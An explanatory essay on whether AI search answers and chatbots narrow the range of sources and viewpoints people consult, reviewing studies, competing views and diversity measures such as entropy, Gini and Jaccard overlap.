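# Measuring whether AI answers narrow the range of sources and views people consult

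## What an AI answer changes between a question and its sources

Search engines used to answer a question with a list of links, and anyone who wanted more than a headline had to open some of them. Google now places a short text written by a language model above the links on many of its results pages, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity reply in prose. These AI answers, which may or may not link to sources, save users time. But people who read them may also open fewer sources, meet fewer points of view, or end up thinking and writing more like everyone else. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) describe the change as a shift from navigation, where users choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, where they read a single answer in a single voice.

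Whether AI answers narrow the range of sources and views people consult is hard to settle, partly because people use "narrowing" to mean quite different losses. Following one question from start to finish helps.

### One question by three routes

Suppose someone wants to know "is nuclear power safe?"

A traditional search engine compares the question with an index, a stored record of much of the web, and returns a results page, a ranked list of usually ten links, each with a short excerpt copied word for word from the page. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the order depends mostly on relevance and the authority of the source, though variety, freshness and personalisation also play a part. For the nuclear question, the list might include an industry association, a United Nations agency, an environmental group,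 an encyclopedia and a newspaper's account of Fukushima. The engine selects these sources but doesn't summarise them. Users can see from the list that the industry association and the environmental group are different parties, but they have to weigh the sources themselves. Many people do little of this. Kirsten and colleagues cite earlier research in which users rarely looked past the first ten results and often didn't look past the first three.

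An AI Overview is the AI answer that Google puts on the results page, usually above the ordinary list of links. Google's search software picks pages, and its language model then picks what to take from them and writes a few sentences or bullet points, with links to some of the sources. The text might open by saying that nuclear power causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal, then mention waste and accidents. The environmental group's case might get its own sentence, half a sentence that doesn't name the group, or no mention at all.

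In conversational search, the user looks for information by chatting with a language model that retrieves documents and summarises them. Instead of an ordinary list of results, the user sees an answer, perhaps some links, and a box for the next question. What the user types there affects which views they see next, since "what do opponents say?" brings up the opposing case in seconds, while "so it's basically fine?" may bring more of the same. The company that writes the answer may also rely on another company to find the pages. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%*, relays a report that ChatGPT's search probably depends in large part on Microsoft's Bing, alongside an index of OpenAI's own. If so, Bing's ranking limits what ChatGPT can draw on.

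### How retrieval and summarising work

Retrieval searches for passages that resemble the question. Older methods count shared words. Newer ones also turn the question and each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A passage about reactor accident mortality can then match "is nuclear power safe?" even if they share no words. The system puts the best matches in the model's input with the question.

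The model then produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time. Each step depends on the question, the retrieved passages, the text so far, and patterns the model learned in training. So an answer can contain material that isn't from any retrieved page. It can also differ between runs, because the process is partly random.

Generative systems differ widely in how much they rely on the web. In September 2025, Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 English queries through Google's ordinary search and five generative systems. The queries came from Bing and ChatGPT logs, and from political topics, science, shopping and current trends. Ordinary search gave ten links, and the typical AI Overview had nine. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that always searched typically gave four links, while a version that could choose whether to search typically gave none.

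The number of links in AI Overviews also varied with the question. The 90th percentile was 17 links, and the lower end was fewer than one. The few AI Overviews with more than 30 links tended to answer open-ended questions, such as which jobs AI agents will replace, while those with two or fewer mostly answered short factual questions. "Is nuclear power safe?" is open-ended, so its AI Overview would probably draw on a fair number of pages.

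Answering from memory does no harm when the fact is fixed. The GPT-4o version with optional search correctly named the capitals of all 249 countries and territories without searching, while the AI Overview, which drew on web pages, gave Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia. Answering from memory failed on current events, where the model reported the boxer Ricky Hatton as alive after his death. On disputed questions, an answer with no retrieved page also gives the user no source to open, and its balance of views comes from training that outsiders can't inspect. Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so the link counts are dated, but the choice between searching and answering from memory remains in every chatbot that can do both.

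### Retrieved, cited and opened pages are different sets

Retrieved pages are those the system fetches, cited sources are those the answer links to, and opened sources are those the user visits. For the nuclear question, a system might fetch twenty pages and link to six, and the user might open one.

These sets are not necessarily nested. A user can skip the six cited pages and open something from the ordinary list below. An answer can also cite a page that doesn't support the sentence beside the link. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of medical references by Wu and colleagues, which found that the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of what the models wrote. Some answers have no citations. In Aral and colleagues' own data, AI Overviews showed references 92% of the time in general but only 50% of the time on questions about Covid.

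Researchers outside the AI companies mostly count cited sources, because those are the ones they can see. Kirsten and colleagues describe pages as "retrieved", "consulted" and "cited" more or less interchangeably, but they count links in each case. Findings about the sources of an AI answer are therefore nearly always about its links. Researchers would need the developer's logs to learn what the model was given, and browsing records to learn what people opened.

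### Where range can shrink

Two kinds of range are at stake along the way. Source range is how many different sources an answer or results page shows, or a user opens, and how evenly attention spreads over them. View range is how many different positions on the question a person meets, and how evenly they appear. Either can shrink at several places:

1. The question asked. Someone who types "nuclear power dangers" has left out half the subject before any software runs.
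2. The pages retrieved. If the ranking favours big, popular sites, a local group's report on a nearby reactor never reaches the model.
3. The pages cited. A model that had twelve pages to work from may link to four.
4. The views stated in the answer. An answer can cite the environmental group for the date of an accident and leave out its argument, so a long list of links is no guarantee of several views.
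5. The pages opened. A satisfied reader may stop at the answer.
6. The beliefs formed. Two people can read the same balanced paragraph, and one of them may remember only the half that suits.
7. The likeness between people. Millions of readers may take away the same few points in much the same words.

An AI Overview can include sources that a results page would have buried, even if its reader opens none of them. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the web domains behind AI Overviews did not appear in Google's ordinary top ten for the same query, and 27% did not appear even in the top hundred, where hardly any user would have scrolled. If readers don't open these sources, a study would correctly report more range if it counted links and less if it counted visits.

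### One person, many people, and the baseline

The last item on the list, similarity between people, is a property of a group, whereas everything before it can happen to a single person. It concerns the collective range, which is the spread of sources, views or ideas across the whole group.

An AI answer can widen the range of views each person sees while narrowing the range that people see as a group. If a thousand people each read a different article about nuclear power, each person's view range is poor, but the group has seen a thousand treatments of the subject. If they all read the same AI answer instead, and it fairly sets out five positions, each person is better informed about the disagreement, but the group has seen only five positions in one wording. People who care most about informing individual citizens would welcome this change, while those who care most about the supply of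 unusual ideas would not, and measurement can't settle that disagreement.

People who ask the same question may not get the same answer. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries two months later, only 18% of the pages behind AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary results. On questions that could be answered "yes", "no" or "neither", some generative systems changed their answer within five minutes in up to 27% of cases. If different people get different answers from different sources, that would be bad for reliability, but it might keep the collective range of sources wider than if everyone got the same answer. Repeated runs from a test account only roughly approximate this variation, because different people also word their questions differently.

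Narrowing, at either level, means a fall in range compared with what the same people would have had without the AI answer, so a measurement depends heavily on what they are assumed to have read instead. Aral and colleagues compare the text of an AI Overview with all the excerpts on the first page of ordinary results, and find less variety in the AI Overview. That is a fair test of what Google displays. But a person who would have read three excerpts and opened one page would have seen a much narrower range than the full page contains, and the same AI Overview might be more varied than what that person would have read.

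Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI features were bringing additional queries to Search. If some of those are questions people would otherwise have let drop, even an answer with three links adds to the sources they see. The opposite happens when someone asks a chatbot instead of borrowing a book on reactor safety or asking a friend who works at a plant. Neither effect can be measured by comparing two kinds of search page.

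### How many searches now produce an AI answer

The best evidence on exposure comes from Aral and colleagues, who held the questions fixed. They took 11,372 English queries from public collections (rounded to 12,000 in the main text) and sent them to Google through a commercial service that simulates searches from different countries. In October and November 2024, they ran the searches for the seven countries where Google then offered AI Overviews. They repeated them for those seven in late summer 2025 and ran them for 236 more countries that autumn.

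In the United States, 42% of the queries produced an AI Overview in 2024 and 67% did in 2025. The queries were identical, so the rise must come from changes on Google's side. AI Overviews expanded from 7 countries to 229. In most of them, 55% to 70% of queries got an AI answer. Iceland had only 7.4%, and France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none.

The increase is solid, but the 67% is not the share of all American searches that return an AI answer. Two thirds of the sample were phrased as questions, and nearly nine in ten queries came from three collections, one of them from the question site Quora. Questions trigger AI Overviews far more often than other searches do. In the seven original countries, the 2025 rates were 74% for questions, 45% for statements and 15% for navigational queries, which people use to reach a particular website. At those rates, the whole sample averages about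 60%, and a sample with equal parts of each type would average about 45%. English queries are also a poor guide to what people in Japan or Brazil see when they search in their own language.

The share of queries that returned an AI answer rose most sharply for Covid, from 1% to 66%. Aral and colleagues connect the rise with the change of US administration and a January 2025 executive order on online speech, and write that exposure rose almost overnight. Their data can't establish the timing or the cause. The Covid set has only 74 queries, and the two snapshots in the original seven countries are about ten months apart, so Google could have made the change at any point between them and for other reasons. The jump does establish that Google can switch on AI answers for a whole subject without most users knowing that it made a decision.

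Exposure has kept growing since. AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Google figures reported in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. Pichai said that AI Mode, Google's chat-style version of search, had passed 1 billion by July and that AI features were sending billions of clicks a week to websites. Without the number of searches, that total doesn't show how often people click through. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, though many of them use it for things other than looking something up.

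OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at about a fifth of Google's in November 2026. In *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, Southern (2026) explains that the company counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and notes that traffic data differ. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI did not say where its figure for Google came from. OpenAI's count leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers from memory, for which the user gets no source.

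Surveys suggest more modest use than the companies' totals do. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that six in ten say they read AI summaries in search results and about half use chatbots. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) puts the share who use chatbots to search for information at 42%, and only 13% get news from them. These self-reports probably miss some exposure, since one in ten respondents weren't sure whether they had ever read an AI summary.

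Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that in October 2026 Pichai said Google was merging AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search into one experience, and that queries in AI Mode run about three times as long as traditional ones. The merger makes narrowing harder to study, because the plain results page is the obvious baseline and people who still use one are getting harder to find. Researchers who want the comparison increasingly have to create it by hiding the AI answer from some users and showing it to others.

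## Four views on whether AI answers narrow what people consult

All sides agree that AI answers have changed how people search. They disagree about how much people read before AI answers, whether reading a summary counts as consulting the pages behind it, and whether the range that matters is one person's or a whole society's. These disagreements have led to four views, and someone could consistently hold two or three of them.

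### One voice in place of many

The most common worry is that people will read an AI answer instead of the sources it draws on. Aral and colleagues warn that AI search could "re-centralize the web" by moving attention from many sources to a single synthesis. Someone who has a finished answer has little reason to open anything else, so they learn of a disagreement only if the answer includes it.

The worry extends to publishers, who earn money from visits through advertising and subscriptions. If visits fall far enough, publishers will pay for less reporting and research, and future AI answers will have less to draw on. The range of sources would then shrink even for people who never use AI search.

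Agarwal and Sen, who ran a field experiment on clicks, argue in the online magazine ProMarket that AI answers replace the visits that keep publishers going. They doubt that licensing fees and opt-outs will be enough to fix this. Large publishers can negotiate fees with Google, but small ones have little bargaining power, so payments might concentrate money and visibility among sites that already have both. According to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026), Britain's competition regulator has ordered Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI answers, with the main obligations taking effect on 3 December 2026. But a publisher that opts out still loses the readers who stop at the AI answer above its link.

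This view would be wrong about readers if people who see AI answers open as many sources as they otherwise would, or if the answers explain the main positions as fully as the pages people used to read. Even if the view is right about readers, it could be wrong about supply, because publishers might make up the lost income elsewhere. Aral and colleagues state the supply argument conditionally and call for more causal research on it.

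### How cheap answers could erode rare knowledge

Peterson (2024) models this worry in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*. Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and useful. The second part matters because people won't use an archive they don't think is worth visiting, even if it is available.

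Suppose someone asks a chatbot "What causes inflation?" and it replies "monetary policy". This is one common answer, but it leaves out the other schools of economic thought. Peterson argues that language models tend to give common answers like this, and that easy access to them could crowd out the rest.

The simulation runs for 100 rounds:

1. The truth is a bell-shaped curve with long tails (a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom). The middle stands for common knowledge and the tails for rare or eccentric knowledge.
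2. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn something. They can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, which is like reading the book. They can pay less for a draw from the middle only, which is like reading the AI summary. Or they can do nothing.
3. The 100 most recent draws, whoever made them, form the public's picture of the truth.
4. Each learner earns a reward for moving the public's picture closer to the truth. When the picture has thin tails, a draw from the tails earns more.
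5. Nobody knows the reward in advance. People estimate it from earlier rounds, and they can be quick or slow to revise the estimate.
6. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives, takes the public's picture for the whole truth, and samples from that narrower range.

Peterson measures the gap between the two curves with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all:

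H(p, q) = (1/√2) · √∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx

A learner's reward is how much the new draw reduces the distance, multiplied by a personal factor for how much that person gains from learning. A draw that cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.1 times that factor.

In step 4, neglected knowledge becomes more valuable, which gives people a reason to fix the problem themselves. Whether they do depends on how much extra effort it takes to use the harder source and how quickly they notice the change. Someone who uses the easier source saves that effort, but everyone shares the damage to public understanding.

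When AI draws cost as much as full ones, the distance from the truth after nine generations is 0.09. A 20% discount raises it to 0.22, and a 50% discount to 0.40. (Peterson describes these as 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.) When people revise their estimates faster, it takes a bigger discount to produce the same distance.

The results depend heavily on two assumptions. By default, AI draws come from within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean, which leaves out more than two fifths of the curve. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, the AI omits only the truly arcane and the effect is minimal. Without new generations in the model, the public's picture loses some of its tails but doesn't keep getting worse. Peterson calls the curve a metaphor. The model explains how easy access to the centre could erode the tails, but it can't show how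 much real AI answers leave out, or whether people mistake what remains for the whole.

The "generations" can also stand for AI systems that draw on each other's output, which people can pass along without meaning to. In an example from *RAG Collapse* (2026), a writer asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article by hand. Software that detects AI text wouldn't flag the article, even though ChatGPT chose the films, and a later AI answer may retrieve it as a source. Writers who all rely on Google's top results cause a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

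Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make the effort to learn about their own situation also add a little to the shared knowledge. An AI system that recommends what to do saves them that effort, so they stop adding to what the community knows.

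*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes the risk seriously but argues that the result depends on how much people cut their effort when AI improves, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It also disputes the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. That assumption looks doubtful, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins.

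Neither model leaves much room for people to correct the problem by noticing when an answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the result that an easy way of copying others need not leave a population better off, because copying works only while somebody else does the learning. The paradox remained when the simulations added an AI system that tracks the population's average. It disappeared when people could notice that a copied answer had failed and relearn the matter for themselves. In everyday search, then, a lot depends on whether people find out that an answer was too narrow. They may never learn that it left out a school of economics, though they would soon discover a wrong train time.

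### More of the web than anyone would have opened

The opposite view is that AI answers broaden what people consult, because people read so little to begin with. Someone who would have opened one or two links is exposed to more sources by a paragraph drawn from nine pages, even if they click on nothing.

Google is the main advocate of the view that an AI answer can draw on a wider range of pages than a list of search results. In remarks quoted in *Google Search boss* (2025), its head of search, Liz Reid, said that a single page rarely covers every part of a long question, so Google splits the question into several queries and looks for pages on each part. For example, "Is nuclear power safe?" might become separate searches on accidents, waste and deaths per unit of electricity. The answer could then use a specialist page on waste storage that would never rank for the broad question.

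Google also says that people now use a wider range of sources. Its *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* reported that people were visiting "a greater diversity of websites" for help with more complex questions, and its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, repeats the claim. *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) added that total clicks from Google's ordinary results to websites had stayed roughly stable over a year, that people were searching more and seeing more links per page, and that traffic was moving towards forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts.

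On this account, the clicks lost to AI answers mostly had little value. Google's Liz Reid told Bloomberg that AI mostly cuts visits in which someone grabs a quick fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. In an interview reported in *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026), she contrasted a page that exists to give the time in Japan, which an AI answer can replace, with fashion blogs, which it can't, because their readers want to hear from particular people. "People don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web," she said.

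Google has an obvious interest in making these claims. They could still be right, but they are hard to check. Google gives no number or definition for its diversity claim, which could mean that each person visits more kinds of site, or that all users together do while each person visits fewer. Total clicks could stay stable while clicks per search fall, if people search more. Agarwal and Sen found no sign that the remaining clicks are of higher quality.

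More links don't necessarily mean more outside sources. Google has been adding links beside the relevant sentences of its AI answers, but some of them don't lead to outside websites (Southern, 2026, *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web*). Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that site owners can now see how many clicks they get from each of these two features. This may lead to better data, but each owner sees only their own site's traffic, and the figures can't show what the same people would have opened without the AI answer.

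There is better evidence that an earlier kind of search broadened what people read. In *Automated Serendipity*, Fletcher and Nielsen (2018) used a 2017 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the UK, the US, Germany and Spain to compare people who had searched for a news topic in the past week with people who hadn't. Respondents ticked the outlets they had used from a list of about 30, and the researchers classed each outlet as left-leaning or right-leaning by its audience's politics.

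In all four countries, people who searched used more outlets and were more likely to use at least one from each side. In the UK and Germany, just under half of those who searched used outlets from both sides, compared with a quarter of those who didn't. People who searched also had a more balanced mix of outlets, although Fletcher and Nielsen had expected personalised results to tilt people's reading towards their own side. The typical ratio of preferred to opposing outlets in the UK and Germany was 3 to 1 among people who searched and 6 to 1 among people who didn't. After controls, the difference in balance held in every country except the US.

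The researchers called this effect automated serendipity, meaning that an algorithm shows people news sources they would not otherwise have used. The study is limited because it relied on people's reports of their own reading. People who search for news may also be more curious to begin with, although the researchers matched the two groups on interest in news and other traits. Google helped fund the study but had no part in the analysis.

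Later web-tracking data from the UK don't depend on people's memory. *More Diverse, More Politically Varied* found that people who reach news through search engines, social media and aggregators have more diverse news diets, but that partisan outlets are also more prominent in those diets. The Reuters Institute's *Why people that use search, social, and aggregators have more diverse news* attributes the greater diversity partly to these people relying less on the BBC.

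The findings support the view that software can widen people's reading, but they concern lists of links, which users had to click to get the news. Fletcher and Nielsen wrote that further research was needed to tell whether the benefit would survive as results pages changed. They also counted outlets, as most of this literature does. Ofcom's *Measuring the diversity of news content online* points out that most of these studies find a larger number of outlets, whereas the public worry is about narrow viewpoints.

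Google's view would be wrong if AI answers drew on fewer sources than people used to open, drew on sources that were more alike, or left out most of the positions in their sources. A fall in clicks alone wouldn't refute Google's view about readers, but it would hurt publishers, who get no visit when someone reads only the summary on Google's page.

### The question is narrow before the answer is

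Other researchers think both sides should start their analysis earlier, with how people word their questions. Someone who asks about "nuclear power dangers" will get information about dangers from a search engine, a chatbot or a busy librarian.

People who hold this view can point to an earlier scare. In 2011 the writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for the idea that algorithms would learn what each user likes and hide everything else. A related fear was the echo chamber, where people hear so much agreement that they overestimate how many others share their opinions. Both ideas spread widely, and in both the supposed cause was largely personalisation.

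The evidence was much less dramatic than the filter bubble theory. In the research that Fletcher and Nielsen review, people who typed the same query often got different results, but mainly because they were in different places. A study of the web histories of 50,000 Americans linked search engine use to more exposure to the other political side. Another study, of more than 100 million clicks, found that people reached a broader range of sources through search than through social media. Fletcher and Nielsen also noticed that most people had rather narrow news diets whether or not they used search engines. They suggest this may be why the theory seemed plausible, because people could see the narrowness around them and the algorithm was an easy explanation.

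If personal habits were the larger cause then, they may still be. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, argue that people's existing beliefs shape the words they search for, and that narrow algorithms then return results that give them little reason to change their minds. If they are right, both users and software contribute to the effect, so a designer could still interrupt it by changing the software.

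Peterson's paper includes a small test of how much wording matters, though with models that are now old. It asked several chatbots which philosophers had said what human well-being depends on, and scored how evenly the answers spread over 2,693 possible names and schools, with 1 meaning perfectly even. The plain question scored about 0.55. Adding the word "diverse" lowered the score, slightly or sharply, for all three models with reported scores. Asking separately about particular regions, such as China or the Islamic world, raised the average to 0.86. But that score pools answers about 34 regions, so much of the variety came from the questions, and a user who asked about only one region would have got answers about only that region.

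The filter bubble precedent also has limits. The worst charges against personalised ranking did not hold up, but a ranked list still shows rival headlines side by side, and a chatbot doesn't have to. A conversation also reveals far more about what the user wants to hear than two or three keywords do. This view would be wrong if neutral questions also brought narrow answers, or if the same slanted question led people to a much narrower set of views in a chatbot than on a results page.

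### Better informed one by one, more alike together

People who hold the last view accept that AI answers may be good for the individual reader, but they worry about the effect of millions of people reading them at once.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that something like this can happen in hiring. They show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong. People usually fear that one shared flaw will someday cause a disaster, just as a single disease can wipe out a field of identical plants.

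In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, with some errors, or use an algorithm that makes fewer errors. The staff rankings are independent, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. A coin toss decides which firm picks first.

Suppose the algorithm ranks the candidates A, C, B, and one firm's staff would have put B first. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire A and C. If one of them trusts its staff, they hire A and B. When B is better than C, firms that both use the algorithm miss the better candidate because neither made its own assessment.

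That could be bad luck, but the theorem concerns averages. It needs two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is still better, on average, than the second name on that list. A firm picking second therefore prefers a fresh ranking to the leftovers of a shared one.
- A firm does better when its rival ranks less accurately, because the rival leaves better people behind.

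If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as a firm's staff and a rival uses it, the firm would rather rely on its own staff, who assess candidates independently. If the algorithm is more accurate, there is a point at which the firm no longer cares which it uses. Adopting the algorithm then gains the firm nothing, and the rival's use of it already leaves the firm worse off because the rival now takes better people. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, both firms will adopt it, although both would be better off if neither had. The loss disappears if the algorithm is nearly perfect, because the firms then hire the best two people.

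The proof applies only partly to reading, because two people can read the same page without depriving each other of anything, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. It matters little for someone who just wants to know whether nuclear power is safe. It matters more where people gain by looking at different things, as scientists do when they choose hypotheses and reporters do when they choose stories. Even in hiring, the damage may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on the loss in a related market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

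*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds the political concern that if a few language models distribute most of what people learn, their owners gain influence over which subjects the public thinks about, even when every answer is accurate.

This view is hard to refute by studying individuals, since it allows that they may show no narrowing. It would be wrong if groups that use AI produced texts and ideas as varied as those of groups that don't. The case for it would also be weaker if people got different enough answers to the same question. Kirsten and colleagues found that the sources shift, but different sources can still lead to the same few points.

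### Five questions of fact

Differences over values aside, the disagreement comes down to five questions that researchers can test:

1. Do people open fewer sources when an AI answer appears? Those who fear replacement need the answer to be yes. Google says the lost visits are mostly trivial ones.
2. Do AI answers cite fewer sources than a results page offers, or a more concentrated set? This is the nearest thing to a real-world test of how much of the curve Peterson's AI draws leave out, and of Google's claim to reach more of the web.
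3. How much depends on the user's wording? If neutral questions bring broad answers, much of the narrowing starts with the person asking.
4. How far does one answer or ranking shift opinion? A one-sided answer matters much less for public judgement if its readers believe afterwards what they believed before.
5. Do people who write with AI produce work that is more alike? The collective view depends on this most, because a group can lose variety while every member's own work improves.

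## Measures of range and what each one misses

Researchers need to quantify range to answer any of these questions. They have borrowed most of their measures from ecology and economics, where people had long argued about how to compare forests and markets. The choice of measure matters because two sensible measures can rank the same two chatbots in opposite orders.

van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, separates three properties that people lump together as diversity. Variety is the number of different types, balance is how evenly items spread across them, and disparity is how much the types differ from each other. Ten newspapers with equal readerships score well on variety and balance. If all ten print the same agency report on a reactor fault, they have almost no disparity.

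### Counting sources and weighing their shares

The simplest measure is n, the number of distinct domains among the links in an answer or the pages a person opens. A domain is a site's name, such as bbc.co.uk.

Suppose an AI answer to "is nuclear power safe?" has ten links. Seven lead to an encyclopedia, and one each leads to an industry association, an environmental group and a newspaper. The number of distinct sites is 4, the same as it would be if the four sites had equal shares of the links.

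The effective number of sources takes the imbalance into account. It is the number of equally used sources that would be as diverse as the actual, uneven set. There are two common versions, in which pᵢ is the share of source i:

N₁ = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

N₂ = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The expression in the first bracket is the Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess where a randomly chosen link leads. In the example it is 0.94, so N₁ is about 2.6. The squared shares add up to 0.52, so N₂ is about 1.9. With four equal shares, N₁ and N₂ would both be 4.

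N₂ is lower because squaring gives extra weight to the biggest share. The 0.52 is also the chance that two links drawn at random, with replacement, lead to the same site. Economists call this sum of squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. N₂ is useful for detecting one dominant site, but it hardly changes when a site with a 1% share disappears, so anyone concerned about small sites also needs N₁ and the plain count.

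The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, captures balance alone. If domain i gets xᵢ links and the average is x̄, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

It is 0 when every domain gets the same number of links and approaches 1 when one domain out of very many gets them all. The example scores 0.45, out of a maximum of 0.75 for four domains.

The Gini index measures only how unevenly links are spread across sites, so it can rise even when the range of sites widens. Suppose a chatbot, over many questions, links to four sites ten times each. Its Gini index is 0. If it keeps those links and adds one link to each of 16 new sites, the index rises to 0.51, even though users now have five times as many sites to choose from. N₁ rises from 4 to about 11. In a study of real answers, *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found that ChatGPT had the highest Gini index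 of four chatbots and also cited the most domains.

Counts and effective numbers both depend on how many links a product shows. In *Scoring With the Engine*, Tannenbaum (2026) counted about 18 links per question in ChatGPT and 4.5 in Microsoft's Copilot, and notes that such figures partly reflect each product's citation policy. An answer with four links can't have an effective number above 4. Comparing only the first four links from each product would be a fairer test of how varied Copilot's choices are, but it would ignore most of the links ChatGPT shows its users.

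Counting domains is also a poor way to count views. Forty local papers can run the same agency story, which adds 40 domains but only one account. Reddit is a single domain with millions of authors who agree on very little, and one good encyclopedia article may set out every serious position on nuclear safety. So a drop in the number of domains doesn't mean that anyone saw fewer views.

Bad sources count the same as good ones, so a site full of invented health advice adds 1 to n, just as a university hospital's site does. Allaham and Diakopoulos classed about 16% of the cited pages they could check as AI-generated, and nearly all of those came from outside the 25 most-cited domains. These rarely cited sites also push diversity scores up. Researchers could remove weak sources before counting, but they would need ratings for them, and the ratings database that Aral and colleagues used covered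 only about a fifth of the domains in their data.

### One reader's range and everyone's

All these measures can describe one person or a whole group, and a small example shows how far apart the two results can be.

If four people look into nuclear safety with an ordinary search engine, and each opens two pages that none of the others open, each person's range is 2 and the collective range is 8. If all four instead get the same AI answer, which cites five pages, each person's range rises to 5 while the collective range falls to 5.

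Ecologists have the same problem when they sample a forest in small plots. They call the average diversity within a plot alpha, the diversity of all plots pooled together gamma, and the diversity between plots beta. As van Dam explains, the three fit together by multiplication if the researcher uses N₁:

gamma = alpha × beta

For the four searchers, alpha is 2 and gamma is 8. Beta is 4 because the searchers behave like four people with nothing in common. For the four readers of the AI answer, alpha and gamma are both 5, and beta is 1 because the readers behave like one person.

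Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests films or news stories, make a similar distinction. *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?* (2024) contrasts diversity within one person's list with aggregate diversity, the diversity of recommendations across all users. It also describes item coverage, the share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user. Item coverage has no direct equivalent in search because nobody has a catalogue of the web.

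The example with four people generously assumes that opened pages can be compared with cited ones. A fair study would compare cited pages with shown pages, or opened pages with opened pages.

It also assumes that everyone gets the same answer. Suppose instead that the four answers share three pages and each cites two more that the others don't. Each person's range is still 5, but the pooled count is now 3 + 8 = 11, more than the 8 from ordinary search. In repeated runs by Kirsten and colleagues, most of the cited pages changed over two months, which suggests that this case is at least as realistic as the first. A researcher who asks each question only once can't tell which case applies.

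Pooled counts also grow with group size. A hundred chatbot users will almost certainly see more pages between them than ten search engine users, whatever effect the software has, so a comparison of collective range needs groups of equal size.

### How much two lists overlap

Jaccard overlap is the usual way to compare two sets of sources, A and B. It is the number of sources in both divided by the number in either:

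J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a results page shows ten domains, an AI answer cites five, and three appear in both, J is 3/12, or 0.25. J can't reach 1 here because the lists have different lengths. Even if all five cited domains came from the results page, J would be only 0.5, so Tannenbaum also reports containment, which divides the overlap by the size of the smaller list. In the example, containment is 3/5, or 0.6.

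Tannenbaum adds a baseline that more studies could copy. It pools all the links that the chatbots gave for a question and works out how much two lists of the same lengths would overlap if each were a random draw from the pool. The expected Jaccard overlap was 0.13 and the actual figure was 0.007, so unequal lengths can't explain the low overlap. (The full set had only 15 questions, all about software for tracking a company's visibility in AI search, which Tannenbaum's company sells.)

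The meaning of a low overlap score depends on which lists are compared. A low score between an AI answer and a results page means that their sources differ, but the AI answer's sources may be more or less varied. A low score between two users' answers is a good sign for the range of sources that users see collectively. A low score between two runs of the same question by the same user may only mean that the system is unstable.

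The number of sources counted also depends on the unit of comparison. Researchers who match exact web addresses count one article at two addresses as two sources, while those who match domains count two opposing columns in the same newspaper as one.

### How far apart the texts are

None of these measures uses the wording of the sources or the answer. The embeddings that search systems use to match texts by meaning offer a way to include it. Aral and colleagues measure what they call response variety, the average distance between every pair of elements in an answer or results page:

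V = [1 / n(n − 1)] · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

Here eᵢ is the embedding of element i, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If three sentences have pairwise distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, V is 0.5.

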